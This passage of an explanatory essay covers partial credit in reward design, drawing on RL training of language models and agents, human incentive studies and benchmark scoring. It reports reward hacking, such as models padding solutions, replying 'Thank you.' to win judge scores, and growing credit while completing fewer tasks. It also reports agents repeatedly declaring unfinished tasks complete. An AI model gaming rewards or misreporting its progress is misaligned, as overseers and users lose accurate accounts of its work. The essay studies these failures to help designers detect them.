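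Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute the problem to summing step scores. If every acceptable step adds to the total, a longer solution scores higher. They instead score a solution by its weakest step. The table compares the two methods on invented step scores between −1 and 1.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
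| Correct, then six restatements | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, six at 0.9 | 7.8 | 0.7 |
| Wrong at the third step | 0.8, 0.7, −0.6 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Wrong, then six restatements | 0.8, 0.7, −0.6, six at 0.9 | 6.3 | −0.6 |
| "Thank you." | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When a solution's score is the sum of its step scores, a padded wrong solution beats a short correct one. If the score is instead that of the weakest step, padding earns nothing and cannot make up for an error. In training, each step up to and including the weakest receives the weakest step's score and later steps receive nothing, which discourages the whole path that led to the mistake. Summing, by contrast, can reward the opening steps of a failed solution and penalise only the calculations that follow. The researchers saw models trained this way learn to describe how they would approach a problem without ever solving it.

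The paper compares summed scores with weakest-step scores on a 7-billion-parameter maths model that averaged 39.5% on five sets of competition-level problems. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average was about 30%. With weakest-step scores, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The paper gives the best saved version an average of 49.3%, but the five results it lists average 48.3%, the same as training on checked answers alone. On one of the problem sets, training with the step scores reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many steps.

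The last row of the table shows an exploit that weakest-step scoring doesn't prevent. A reply with no mathematics in it has no weak step to penalize. At training step 270, the rate of correct answers fell sharply while the judge's scores went up, and the model was producing replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. The judge scores each step without being told whether more will follow, so it had accepted these as harmless openings.

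Providing correct answers for about a tenth of the 8,000 training problems prevented this, and the average rose to 53.3%. Almost all of the gain came from one problem set, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average across the other four sets rose by less than a point. The experiment therefore supports using some checked answers to keep training stable, but it is weaker evidence of how much they improve a model's mathematics.

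### Step rewards for agents in 2026

Agents that take dozens of actions need partial credit more than models that solve maths problems do. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. The four kinds of task were choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and finishing the sound and transitions. A language model scored each turn. A program, a different language model, or both gave the finished work a separate outcome score.

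The researchers compared three rewards over 50 rounds of training. One used only the outcome, another added the turn scores at a fixed weight, and the third held their weight constant until round 20, then reduced it to zero by round 30 and kept it there. On films the model had not seen in training, its average outcome score over all four kinds of task rose from 0.284 to 0.413 with the outcome-only reward, and to 0.447 when the turn scores were faded out. The table gives the scores for sound and transitions alone.

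| Reward | Sound and transitions |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.152 |
| Outcome only | 0.201 |
| Turn scores at a fixed weight | 0.239 |
| Turn scores faded out | 0.293 |

With the fixed weight, the model did worse than the outcome-only version on each of the other three kinds of task. At first, the turn scores helped the model use its tools better and look at the footage more often. Later, its turn scores kept rising while it completed fewer tasks, reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls. Gradually removing the credit kept the early benefit and avoided much of the later damage.

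The benefit was largest for sound and transitions, where attempts were longest (87 turns on average before training), but this result comes from only 26 test tasks. On choosing and trimming shots, no version with turn scores beat the outcome-only reward. Only language models judged the finished work, so the outcome score is itself a proxy.

*RLVP* (2026) is similarly cautious, describing most learned step rewards as fragile under optimisation pressure. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that long tasks often need no partial credit at all. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to operate everyday apps by writing code, rewarding it only for complete success and letting it attempt each task many times. Its score rose by more than 50 percentage points, and it topped the public leaderboard in February 2026. They also changed the training method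 to keep the model from drifting, so the reward alone does not account for the gain.

### A check on two numbers

The basic check is to plot average credit and the share of tasks completed on the same chart throughout training. In an invented example, the chart might show credit rising from 0.4 to 0.8 while the share of tasks completed falls from 20% to 15%.

The designer should first check whether the fall in completion is real. A drop from 20 successes to 15 on 100 test tasks could easily be chance, but a drop from 200 to 150 on 1,000 tasks is unlikely to be. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training runs on one or a few processors, mentions a comparison on 36 examples whose ranking changed when the test grew to 500. But even if completion had stayed level, the doubling of credit would need an explanation.

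Next, the designer can split the credit into its parts. Suppose each task has five milestones in a fixed order, each worth 0.2, and the fifth is completing the task. These invented figures produce the same averages:

| Milestone | Reached early in training | Reached late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 35% | 98% |
| 4 | 25% | 87% |
| 5 (task complete) | 20% | 15% |
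| Average credit | 0.40 | 0.80 |

All the extra credit comes from the first four milestones. Among attempts that reached the fourth milestone, the share that failed to finish rose from 20% early in training to 83% late in training.

The designer should now read a few dozen of those unfinished attempts. If the learner stopped with time left, the credit has probably replaced the goal. If it tried the last step and failed, that step may need easier practice tasks or better examples. If it ran out of time, the designer should check how it spent the time. It also helps to compare early and recent attempts at tasks that the learner completed early in training and now fails.

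Another test is to go back to a version saved before completion began to fall and continue training it without the credit. If completion recovers, the credit was probably responsible. If it keeps falling, something else is wrong with the training.

When the reward rises and test results fall, Verma similarly advises inspecting the components of the reward, auditing the learner's behaviour, and then making the reward depend on correctness. In one run in the book, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. This is one practitioner's experience, not a controlled comparison, but it shows how long a rising reward can hide a problem. The checks also have to be frequent, because in one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, training collapsed within five steps of the first visible sign, a burst of long, repetitive answers that the checking program had marked correct.

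### Repairs and what they cost

The most direct repair is to *count credit only when the learner reaches the goal*. Failures then earn nothing, however much progress they made, so stopping early no longer pays. The price is that the reward becomes sparse again. When training compares attempts in groups, a group teaches the model nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $n$ contains both results with probability

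$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

Pu and colleagues calculate that at a 5% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 34% in a group of eight attempts and 81% in a group of 32. At a 1% success rate, reaching 80% takes about 160 attempts per task. A designer who can run that many may not need partial credit.

Giving extra credit only to successful attempts still leaves some room for exploitation. If success earns 1 point and the extra credit has no limit, a policy that succeeds half the time and collects 1 extra point per success averages 1.0. That beats the 0.8 average of a policy that succeeds 80% of the time and collects nothing extra. The learner may also reach a right answer by faulty reasoning, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists among the common forms of reward hacking.

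*Capping the credit* limits how much the learner can gain by collecting it. If a success earns 1 and the extra credit can never exceed 0.25, every success earns more than every failure, as in TEV. The lower the cap, the closer two policies' success rates must be for the reward to favour the one that succeeds less often. With a cap of 0.25, the rates must differ by less than 25 percentage points (20 in TEV, where every success earns the full extra credit). With a cap of 0.05, they must differ by less than 5 points.

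The cap protects less than it seems to when training divides each group's rewards by their spread, as many systems do. If seven attempts earn nothing and the eighth fails with 0.05 of credit, that failure is reinforced exactly as strongly as a success among seven failures would be. So on tasks the learner never completes, a small credit affects training as much as a large one.

The strictest cap is zero, which lets steps lose reward but never gain it. Gao and colleagues did this by subtracting a threshold from each step score and setting any positive result to zero. They also tried rewarding each step with its own score minus the next step's score, so that the scores cancel when summed and extra steps add nothing to the total. Together, the two changes removed the damage but brought only a small benefit, with the model solving 31.4% of the problems, against 30.6% when it was rewarded for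 correct answers alone.

Two agent studies from 2026 also use penalties. *HIPIF* penalises clear errors, such as repeating an action that produces the same result, and *Lean4AgenticRL* deducts a point for steps that match a list of known tricks. Penalties discourage bad steps but don't show the agent a good one, and a list covers only the tricks its author thought of. When Cheng and colleagues stopped rewarding answers that a program flagged as repetitive, the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed.

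*Fading the credit out* works if the learner can already reach the goal sometimes, but the designer has to choose when to do it. Removing the credit too early returns the learner to a reward it almost never earns, while keeping it too long may leave the learner with habits that are hard to undo. A fade between rounds 20 and 30 worked for the trailer editors, but the travel planners showed that no fixed schedule suits every learner. A designer can pause the fade if the number of completed tasks starts to fall.

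The last repair is to *keep a separate final check that earns no credit*, such as the hidden tests in SpecBench. This check can reveal problems that the credit hides, but it doesn't change what the learner pursues, so it must be combined with another repair. Good checks also take a lot of work to write. SpecBench averages 93 hidden tests per task, compared with 59 visible ones, and the hidden tests must cover the same requirements without copying the visible tests.

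Hidden tests also become less reliable as a check the more a designer uses them to make choices. If a designer saves fifty versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best on the hidden tests, that score is partly luck. If the designer then adjusts the reward until the score improves, the hidden tests have become another target, even though the learner never sees them. A designer who expects to make many such choices needs two sets of hidden tests, one for choosing between versions and one to run only at the end.

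## Rewarding people for milestones

A milestone can change how hard someone works even if reaching it earns no reward. In *Cultivating Competence, Self-Efficacy, and Intrinsic Interest through Proximal Self-Motivation*, the psychologists Albert Bandura and Dale Schunk (1981) worked with 40 children who were far behind in arithmetic and disliked it. Three groups taught themselves subtraction from 42 pages of exercises over seven half-hour sessions. Bandura and Schunk suggested that one group finish six pages each session and that another finish all 42 by the end of the seventh. The third group worked without a goal, and a fourth did not get the exercises.

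Six pages a session for seven sessions comes to 42 pages, so both goals required the same amount of work. The children with the nearer goal learned more subtraction, grew more confident that they could do it, and did more of it later when free to choose. The goal of 42 pages had no detectable effect, though with about ten children per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. A child aiming for six pages knows after half an hour whether she has managed it, but one aiming for 42 has to wait until the last session.

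Later work supports the general idea. FORRT's *Goals as Reference Points*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that Au and Feldman (2024) replicated 1999 studies by Heath and colleagues. They found that participants were more willing to make an effort for near goals than for distant ones, and expected a better chance of reaching the overall goal when the subgoals were closer. Participants judged situations described to them, so these studies are less direct evidence than a child's test results.

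### Faster purchases near a free coffee

In the 1930s the psychologist Clark Hull found that rats in a straight runway ran faster as they got closer to the food. Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006) looked for the same pattern among customers of a university café, who received a stamp for each coffee and a free coffee after ten stamps. On 949 completed cards, the average wait between purchases fell by 0.7 days, or 20%, from the start of the card to the end. A typical customer bought about eleven coffees a month instead of the nine they would have bought at their initial pace.

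Two comparisons suggest that the customers were not simply forming a habit. Among 110 people who went on to fill a second card, the estimated wait between purchases rose from 2.1 days at the end of the first card to 3.1 days at the start of the next, then fell again. Another 42 customers carried a similar card but received $20 for taking part, however many coffees they bought. Their purchases slowed as the card filled up.

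The pattern may not hold for everyone. The main analysis included only completed cards, so it left out people who lost interest. When Kivetz and colleagues bought back 73 unfinished cards, they found no general acceleration on them. *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (2020) raises a similar doubt about the badges that these sites award to active users, because average behaviour may change even if many users do not respond to badges at all.

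The effect extends beyond coffee. Kivetz and colleagues also studied a website that gave people a $25 gift certificate for rating 51 songs, and people rated more songs per visit as they approached the total. *On The Limited Cost of Consistency In Points-Based Rewards Programs* (2025) describes a golf course with a "Buy 10, Get One Free" offer. Its customers became steadily harder for other courses to attract as they got closer to the free round, but their loyalty dropped back to its original level once they had claimed it.

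A person can also speed up without having made any progress. In Kivetz and colleagues' account, effort depends on the share of the original distance that remains:

$$d = \frac{r-n}{r},$$

where $r$ is the number of stamps required and $n$ is the number already on the card. To test this, they gave 108 customers either an empty card with ten spaces or a card with twelve spaces and two free stamps. Everyone had to buy ten coffees, but $d$ started at 1 on the empty card and at 0.83 on the other. Customers with the free stamps took an average of 12.7 days to buy their ten coffees, compared with 15.6 days for the rest.

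In *The Endowed Progress Effect*, Joseph Nunes and Xavier Drèze (2006) got a similar result from 300 car wash customers. Half received an empty card with eight spaces, and half received a card with ten spaces and two stamps already in place. Of those with the head start, 34% filled the card, compared with 19% of the others. The café result only just reached statistical significance, so the second team's finding in another business strengthens the evidence for the effect.

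Customers do nothing to earn the free stamps, but the stamps don't harm their planning because the card shows exactly how many purchases remain. A novelist who counts fifty pages of notes as the start of her manuscript may also write faster, but she could badly underestimate how much work is left.

### Progress as permission to do something else

In *Goals as Excuses or Guides* (2005), Ayelet Fishbach and Ravi Dhar found that a sense of progress can also weaken people's efforts. They asked dieters to mark how far they were from their ideal weight. On some forms the scale went up to 25 pounds, which made the gap look small, and on others it stopped at 5 pounds, which made the same gap look large. The dieters then chose between an apple and a chocolate bar. Of those given the 25-pound scale, 85% chose the chocolate, compared with 58% of those given the 5-pound scale.

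In another of their experiments, students who thought about how much progress they had made by studying became more interested in spending time on other things, while students who thought about how committed they were to their studies became less interested. A student can take the same evening of studying as a sign either that the work is under control or that it matters.

The loyalty cards and the diet may have produced opposite results because a customer with eight stamps gets nothing unless she buys two more coffees, whereas a dieter who has lost eight pounds keeps that benefit and can also enjoy some chocolate. Milestones therefore seem safer when the reward depends on finishing. If they mark progress toward a goal with no clear end, the person giving credit might do better to praise the commitment behind the work than to announce how much is done.

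### Near misses and uncertain rewards

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries on a slot machine with the third one position too low. Near misses are useful for studying partial credit because they involve no real progress. The next spin is as likely to win as after any other loss.

Luke Clark and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, tested near misses on a simplified slot machine with two reels. A spin won one time in six and stopped one position away from a win two times in six. Forty volunteers found near misses less pleasant than clear losses, but near misses made them more eager to keep playing, at least when they had chosen the winning symbol themselves. Brain scans of 15 other volunteers showed activity after near misses in areas that also responded to wins.

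Experiments that measured how long people kept playing, rather than how much they wanted to, have disagreed about near misses. In *Near Wins Prolong Gambling on a Video Lottery Terminal*, Côté and colleagues (2003) found that people who had seen near misses played about a third more games than people who had not. In *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2020) reviewed the evidence and ran stricter tests, first with pigeons and then with people, measuring how long play continued after all payouts stopped. Neither group played longer after near misses than after clear losses. Skinner had proposed the effect in the 1950s, and the brain scans made it seem well established, but it is unclear whether near misses keep people gambling.

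There is better evidence that people keep going when they do not know how large their next reward will be. In *The Fun and Function of Uncertainty*, Shen, Hsee and Talloen ran four experiments between 2015 and 2018 that compared a fixed reward with one that was sometimes equal to it and sometimes smaller. The fixed reward was always the better offer financially.

| Activity | Fixed reward | Uncertain reward | Repetitions, fixed | Repetitions, uncertain |
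|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laps of a running track | 5 points | 3 or 5 points | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| Practice rounds for a maths test | 2 stars | 1 or 2 stars | 4.9 | 8.6 |
| Buying sticking plasters | 10 cents back | 5 or 10 cents back | 9.4 | 13.6 |
| Paid surveys, among those who began | HK$40 | HK$20 or HK$40 | 20.3 | 26.0 |

Shen and colleagues think people enjoy finding out what they have won. If so, the effect should disappear when people have to wait to find out. In the maths experiment, a third group drew cards worth one or two stars but had to leave them face down until the practice period was over. They did only 3.7 rounds, slightly fewer than the group with the fixed reward. Variety alone did not help either. Buyers who could see the mixture of 5-cent and 10-cent coupons in advance made 8.7 purchases, about as many as those who always got 10 cents.

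The effect also appears only after people have begun. Among workers offered an uncertain rate, 67% completed at least one survey, compared with 88% of those offered the fixed rate. People who have not yet experienced the surprise of the uncertain reward see only a riskier and less generous offer.

This makes the survey figures harder to interpret. The uncertain rate put off more people, and those who accepted it may have been keener from the start, which would raise the average number of surveys per worker. The two groups completed almost the same number of surveys in total, 4,265 at the uncertain rate and 4,180 at the fixed one, though the uncertain rate cost about a quarter less. The running result also needs some caution, because it came from 82 people and laps varied so much in the uncertain group that a few enthusiasts could account for much of the difference.

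All four experiments counted repetitions. Each lap is progress for someone who wants to run more, but a surprise after every page might lead the novelist to write more pages without writing a better book.

### Points that replace planning

People often avoid a step that is unpleasant now but pays off later. Lieder and Griffiths, in *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification*, used potential-based shaping to assign points meant to correct this. They recruited 250 people online to play a game about flying a plane between six cities. Each city offers two flights, and the screen shows how many points each flight gains or loses. After every flight, the round has a one in six chance of ending, which affects planning in the same way as a discount factor of 5/6. Each person played 24 rounds and could earn a bonus of up to $2 by scoring well.

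Only one loop makes a profit in the long run. It has four flights:

| Flight | Original points | Points with ideal credit |
|---|---|---|
| Smithsville to Jonesville | 140 | 2 |
| Jonesville to Williamsville | −30 | 2 |
| Williamsville to Bakersville | −70 | 2 |
| Bakersville to Smithsville | −30 | 2 |

The original points add up to a gain of 10 per loop. A player who looks only one flight ahead will choose the wrong flight at Williamsville, because the flight to Brownsville loses 30 points and the right one loses 70. Finding the right route requires looking four flights ahead.

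To calculate the ideal credit, Lieder and Griffiths set Φ for each city to the total a player could expect from there under the best policy. This comes to about −29 for Williamsville, 49 for Bakersville and −15 for Brownsville. By the formula γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the credit for flying from Williamsville to Bakersville is

$$\tfrac{5}{6} \times 49 - (-29) \approx 70,$$

which exactly offsets the loss of 70 points. The credit for flying to Brownsville is only about 16 points, so that flight still loses between 13 and 14. The researchers then added the same small amount to every flight, a little under 2 points, to keep the average reward unchanged. This could not affect the best policy because players had no control over how long a round lasted. The screen now showed 2 points for Bakersville and −12 for Brownsville. In every city, the best flight showed 2 points and the other showed zero or less,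 so a player could choose well without looking ahead at all.

Another group received credit from a rougher potential, which was 140 at Smithsville, where the most profitable flight starts, and fell with the number of flights needed to get there. This reduced the foresight required to two or three flights. A further group received a bonus of 50 points for each flight that brought the plane closer to Smithsville but paid no penalty for flying away, much like the simulated cyclist that rode in circles. The last group saw the original points. To compare the groups, the researchers scored everyone's choices by the original points:

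| Credit | Median score per round |
|---|---|
| None | −18.75 |
| Ideal potential | 5.00 |
| Distance-based potential | −5.00 |
| One-sided bonus | −21.25 |

Both potentials clearly improved people's choices. The one-sided bonus made people decide faster, in 1.12 seconds instead of 1.72, but not clearly better. It drew players into a loop from Jonesville to Clarksville to Smithsville and back, on which the original gains and losses cancel out. In Jonesville, they chose the right flight less often in the last five rounds than in the first five. This matches what happens to programs, but it is limited evidence that practice made the bonus more harmful, because people with the original points also got worse in one city.

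The result for the distance-based potential is more useful, because designers rarely know the ideal potential. The distance-based one required only a map and a rough idea of where the largest gain was, yet it removed most of the loss. The experiment does not show that people learned to plan, because the altered points stayed on the screen throughout.

In a second experiment with 400 recruits, Lieder and Griffiths kept the payments unchanged and showed the credit as stars, which had no cash value but earned promotions from trainee pilot to senior captain. When the stars showed the sum of the payment and the credit, the median result improved from a loss of $0.73 per round to a gain of $0.17. That was not reliably different from the $0.42 people gained when the researchers built the credit into the payments. When the stars showed only the credit, the median loss was $0.50, which was not reliably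 better than with no stars. The instructions had told these players to add the stars and dollars themselves, but apparently this was too much trouble to do for every flight.

Other experiments also suggest the form of the points matters. In *Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rucker, Watson and colleagues (2021) asked people to touch as many valuable targets as they could with a mouse in 15 seconds. The researchers studied how skilled people played to work out which targets were worth pursuing, and changed the points to match. Some groups of new players then touched more targets than a control group, though nobody had told them that the number of targets was the real measure of success.

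Points can also make a task more enjoyable without improving the result. In *Gamification Box* (2026), 118 people memorised syllables, some with rewards along the way and some without. Those with rewards rated the task as more fun (3.90 against 3.45). They also recalled slightly more syllables (8.2 against 7.6), but that difference could easily be chance, and they were no better at recognising the syllables later.

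People who know the goal may partly resist points unrelated to it. In *Designing Rewards for Rewarding Designs* (2026), participants designed chairs while a program scored their work. Their average score rose by 19 points when the scoring matched the design goal, and still rose by 10 when it had nothing to do with the goal. The players in the flight game could not resist in this way, because they saw only the altered points.

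### Praise as payment or as information

Parents who give a two-year-old candy for using the toilet may hope he learns that using the toilet is right, but he could instead learn that it is a good way to get candy. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues studied which of these lessons people intend when they teach.

Both lessons lead to the same behaviour for a single action, but to different behaviour when a task has several steps. If a dog's owner gives it a biscuit for every step along the path to the house, a dog that takes the biscuits as information goes inside, while a dog that just wants biscuits keeps walking back and forth. An owner who expects the dog to act just to get biscuits should therefore avoid rewarding it for repeating the same steps.

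The researchers drew a garden as a three by three grid. The dog had to go up the left side and along the top to reach the house, without stepping on the flowerbeds. Forty people each watched 24 different dogs make one move and responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), where the midpoint meant no response. They also judged which mixtures of rewards and punishments a dog would prefer to nothing.

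Of the 39 people with usable answers, 36 created at least one loop that, by their own judgement, the dog would enjoy. A dog could follow the path most of the way, cut back through the flowerbeds to the start, and gain an average of 1.2 points per lap, which is more than a few treats are worth. Fifteen people mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house.

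Ho and colleagues tested whether people use praise to give information but biscuits as an incentive. They gave 80 more people scales with either only physical responses, such as a shock or a biscuit, or only verbal ones, such as scolding or praise. Loops appeared in the answers of 36 of the 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of the 40 with the verbal one.

These results alone don't prove that people meant their feedback as information. Each dog made only one move, so the teachers never saw a dog exploit a loop and may not have thought of the possibility. Ho and colleagues therefore ran further experiments in which people trained one dog as it improved, or taught programs that responded to their feedback. They report that people in all of these experiments showed the same strong tendency to use rewards as signals.

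A teacher who praises a novelist for each good chapter can usually rely on her to understand that she should finish the book. The same feedback would be unsafe for a reinforcement learning program. A designer who trains such a program on rewards from people can either convert the rewards into a potential function or have the program treat them as evidence about which actions are right.

### Paying for early results

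A bonus can show employees what their employer wants, but it also gives them a reason to collect it whether or not the employer benefits. Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) gathers examples of organisations that reward one thing while hoping for another. Universities, for instance, hope professors will teach well but promote them mainly for research.

Kerr also compared American soldiers in two wars. In the Second World War, most soldiers could go home only when the war was won, so they had a personal reason to help win it. In Vietnam, a soldier went home after a fixed tour of duty, so he in effect earned credit for each day served and had a reason to avoid danger until the tour ended. The wars differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much this rule affected the soldiers' behaviour. But the incentive resembles that of the manager who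 leaves a project's risky stage until last.

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso (2013) studied a related problem in a laboratory. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds and chose its location, recipe and price. Each started with a report from a previous manager who had made a reasonable profit in the business district. A stand near the school could earn more, but only with a different recipe and price, so anyone who moved there would probably lose money at first.

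Some participants received a fixed wage, and others received half the profit from all 20 rounds. A third group received half the profit from only the last ten rounds, so mistakes in the early rounds did not reduce their pay. By the final round, about 80% of this group were selling near the school, compared with about 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those paid for profit in every round.

Paying for profit in every round produced the worst result, even though it gave earlier and more frequent feedback than paying only for the later rounds. Early profit was a poor measure of progress because people got no credit for finding out which recipes failed. They were also penalised for leaving a safe strategy, much as rewarding a learner for getting closer to a goal penalises it for backing out of a dead end. The café's customers already knew what they had to do, so the stamps only had to keep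 them motivated.

Ederer and Manso also told some participants that the experiment would end for them halfway through if their early profits were too low. This threat discouraged exploration even under the contract that didn't base pay on early profits. A payment to participants who were stopped early reduced this effect. An employer that wants people to try uncertain methods therefore has to consider how it treats them after an early failure as well as what it pays for success. For example, if a publisher offers a novelist a large bonus for an original book but will cancel her contract if the first three chapters disappoint, she has a good reason to make those chapters conventional.

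## Scoring and reporting unfinished attempts

An employer needs to know how a failed attempt went before deciding how to treat it. A novelist who gives up after 200 of a planned 300 pages has still written two thirds of a book.

People who test AI agents often report two numbers. The *completion rate* is the share of attempts that reach the goal. The *partial score* is the average credit per attempt, with a finished attempt counting as 1.

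### A task with 32 steps

Suppose a task has 32 steps in a fixed order and ends at the first error. Each step succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened at the steps before it. The chance of finishing is $p^{32}$. An attempt completes step $k$ only if the first $k$ steps all succeed, which has probability $p^k$, so the average number of steps completed is

$$p + p^2 + \dots + p^{32} = \frac{p\,(1-p^{32})}{1-p}.$$

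| Reliability per step | Average steps completed | Average share of steps | Attempts that finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 27% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 48% | 19.4% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 85% | 72.5% |
| 99.9% | 31.5 | 98% | 96.8% |

At 95% reliability per step, an agent completes almost half of a 32-step task on average, but few attempts are close to that average. Just under a fifth complete all 32 steps, and the rest fail after an average of 11.3 steps.

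The average number of steps is more useful when the agent is weak. At 90% reliability, there is an even chance that 20 attempts will all fail. If they do, a tester who recorded only successes could not tell this agent from a hopeless one, but the average number of steps would show the difference.

These figures assume that steps are equally reliable and independent, which is rarely true of real tasks. An agent might complete the whole task when it understands it and fail at once when it doesn't. If it understands 19.4% of the time, it has the same completion rate as the agent with 95% reliability, but it averages only 6.2 steps. Another agent might never fail until the last step and succeed there 19.4% of the time, averaging 31.2 steps. A tester therefore can't work out the completion rate from the average without knowing where attempts fail. Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes,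 so an error doesn't always end the attempt.

The UK AI Security Institute tests agents on *The Last Ones*, a task of the same length that simulates an attack on a company's network. The task has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses results from five independent runs. If five runs averaged 16 steps, all five might have stopped halfway, or two might have finished while the other three stopped after about five steps. The second result would worry the network's owner much more, because the agent would have reached the protected data twice. The average is the same in both cases, so a report should also give the number of completed runs.

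### Two scores for the same runs

*OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026) gives both scores for the same runs. It has 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from an email inbox, a bank's website and an earlier report. After each attempt, the scoring system compares the final state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, 27 per task on average. The agent can meet the checkpoints in any order and gets partial credit for those it meets, but it completes the task only with full credit.

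The table shows the results for three models that could take several actions at a time. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the average score on the tasks that the model did not complete.

| Model | Completion rate | Partial score | Score on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

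GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7, despite completing five or six fewer tasks, because it earned more credit on the tasks it failed. A separate analysis of one run per model found that GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of tasks and Opus 4.7 on 31%.

Comparing GPT-5.5's partial score of 49.5% with Opus 4.7's completion rate of 18.2% would make GPT-5.5 look almost three times as good, although it finished less work. A careless reader could easily miss the mistake because both numbers are correct percentages from the same test.

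The two scores can also respond differently to the same change. When Opus 4.7 had to take one action at a time, its completion rate fell from 18.2% to 13.9%, but its partial score barely changed, at 49.1%. The drop in completion amounts to about five tasks, and some of it may be luck. The models in this comparison completed none of the longest tasks, which take a person more than 163 minutes, though their partial scores stayed high. This is broadly consistent with the 32-step calculation, since a longer task has more places to go wrong.

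Scores with the same name may come from different tests. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 21.2% completion and a partial score of 53.3% for its largest model, which puts it just ahead of Opus 4.8 on one measure and just behind on the other. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets its agent type shell commands as well as click, while the official baselines mostly only click. It also uses a different language model to play the user and judge the work. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports results on only the 82 tasks that run offline and counts one task as zero because the setup failed, which can lower both of its scores by up to 1.2 percentage points. These choices are all acceptable, but they can easily affect scores by more than a gap of one or two points between models.

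Partial credit also needs more checking than a pass-or-fail score. The OSWorld researchers looked for ways an agent could earn it without doing the task. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the scoring program checks only the places along it, an agent can get credit for a driving route. They also looked for the reverse error, where a correct answer loses its points because of a harmless difference in formatting.

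### Scores taken during the attempt

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li and colleagues, October 2026) has 77 tasks, including the 30 software reconstruction tasks discussed earlier. In each of those 30, the agent sees how the original software behaves in six situations. The grader then tests the agent's copy in three others, so an agent that has only memorised the six examples should score poorly. A six-stage ladder converts the results into a score between 0 and 1.

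Most of the other tasks give credit for subtasks or use a continuous measure. One has the agent play a superhuman chess program and scores it by how long it survives before checkmate. This separates weak players from very weak ones, which counting wins would not. But an agent that drags out a lost position can score higher than one that plays boldly and loses quickly, so the score is a poor guide to how well an agent would do against a beatable opponent.

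Li and colleagues report both complete passes, which score 1, and "soft passes", which score at least 0.95. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 0.69, with a soft pass on 37 of the 77 tasks and a complete pass on 33. Whether the four near-misses count as finished depends on what is wrong with them. A slightly wrong chart may be acceptable in a report, but a wrong digit in a bank transfer is not.

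The grader also scored the work every 30 minutes during attempts that could last three hours. 42% of the soft passes came after the first hour, and 21% came after the second. With a one-hour limit, the model Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth. Its steps took 141 seconds each on average, compared with 23 for the fastest model, though it did not need unusually many of them. Reports should therefore state the time limit alongside the completion rate, and a ranking under a time limit partly measures how fast a company's computers respond.

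A few agents' scores fell as they kept working. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles, where a bad move can ruin a good position. A single score at the end would not distinguish these agents from ones that never got far, which need more ability, whereas an agent that destroyed good work might only need to save a copy of it.

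The agents' statements about their progress were unreliable. They could declare a task finished at any time, and the system then checked the work and sent them back if it was incomplete. Of all declarations, 92% came in runs that never passed. This figure overstates how many runs involved a false claim, because a correct declaration ends the run, whereas an agent can make many false ones in a single run. GPT-6 Astra, for example, declared success an average of 24 times in each run it never solved. Even so, a tester who relied on the agents' statements would badly overestimate their progress. The check also helped the agents by showing them when something was still wrong, so a client who accepted the first declaration would have received less complete work.

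### The dispute over sudden abilities

An earlier dispute about language models centred on all-or-nothing scoring. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, then their scores rose steeply. If abilities really arise this way, tests on small models give little warning of what larger ones will do.

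Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the way researchers score the answers can create the jump. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts only if all five are right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises steadily with the size of the model, the chance of a correct answer does not:

| Chance per digit | Chance of a correct answer |
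|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

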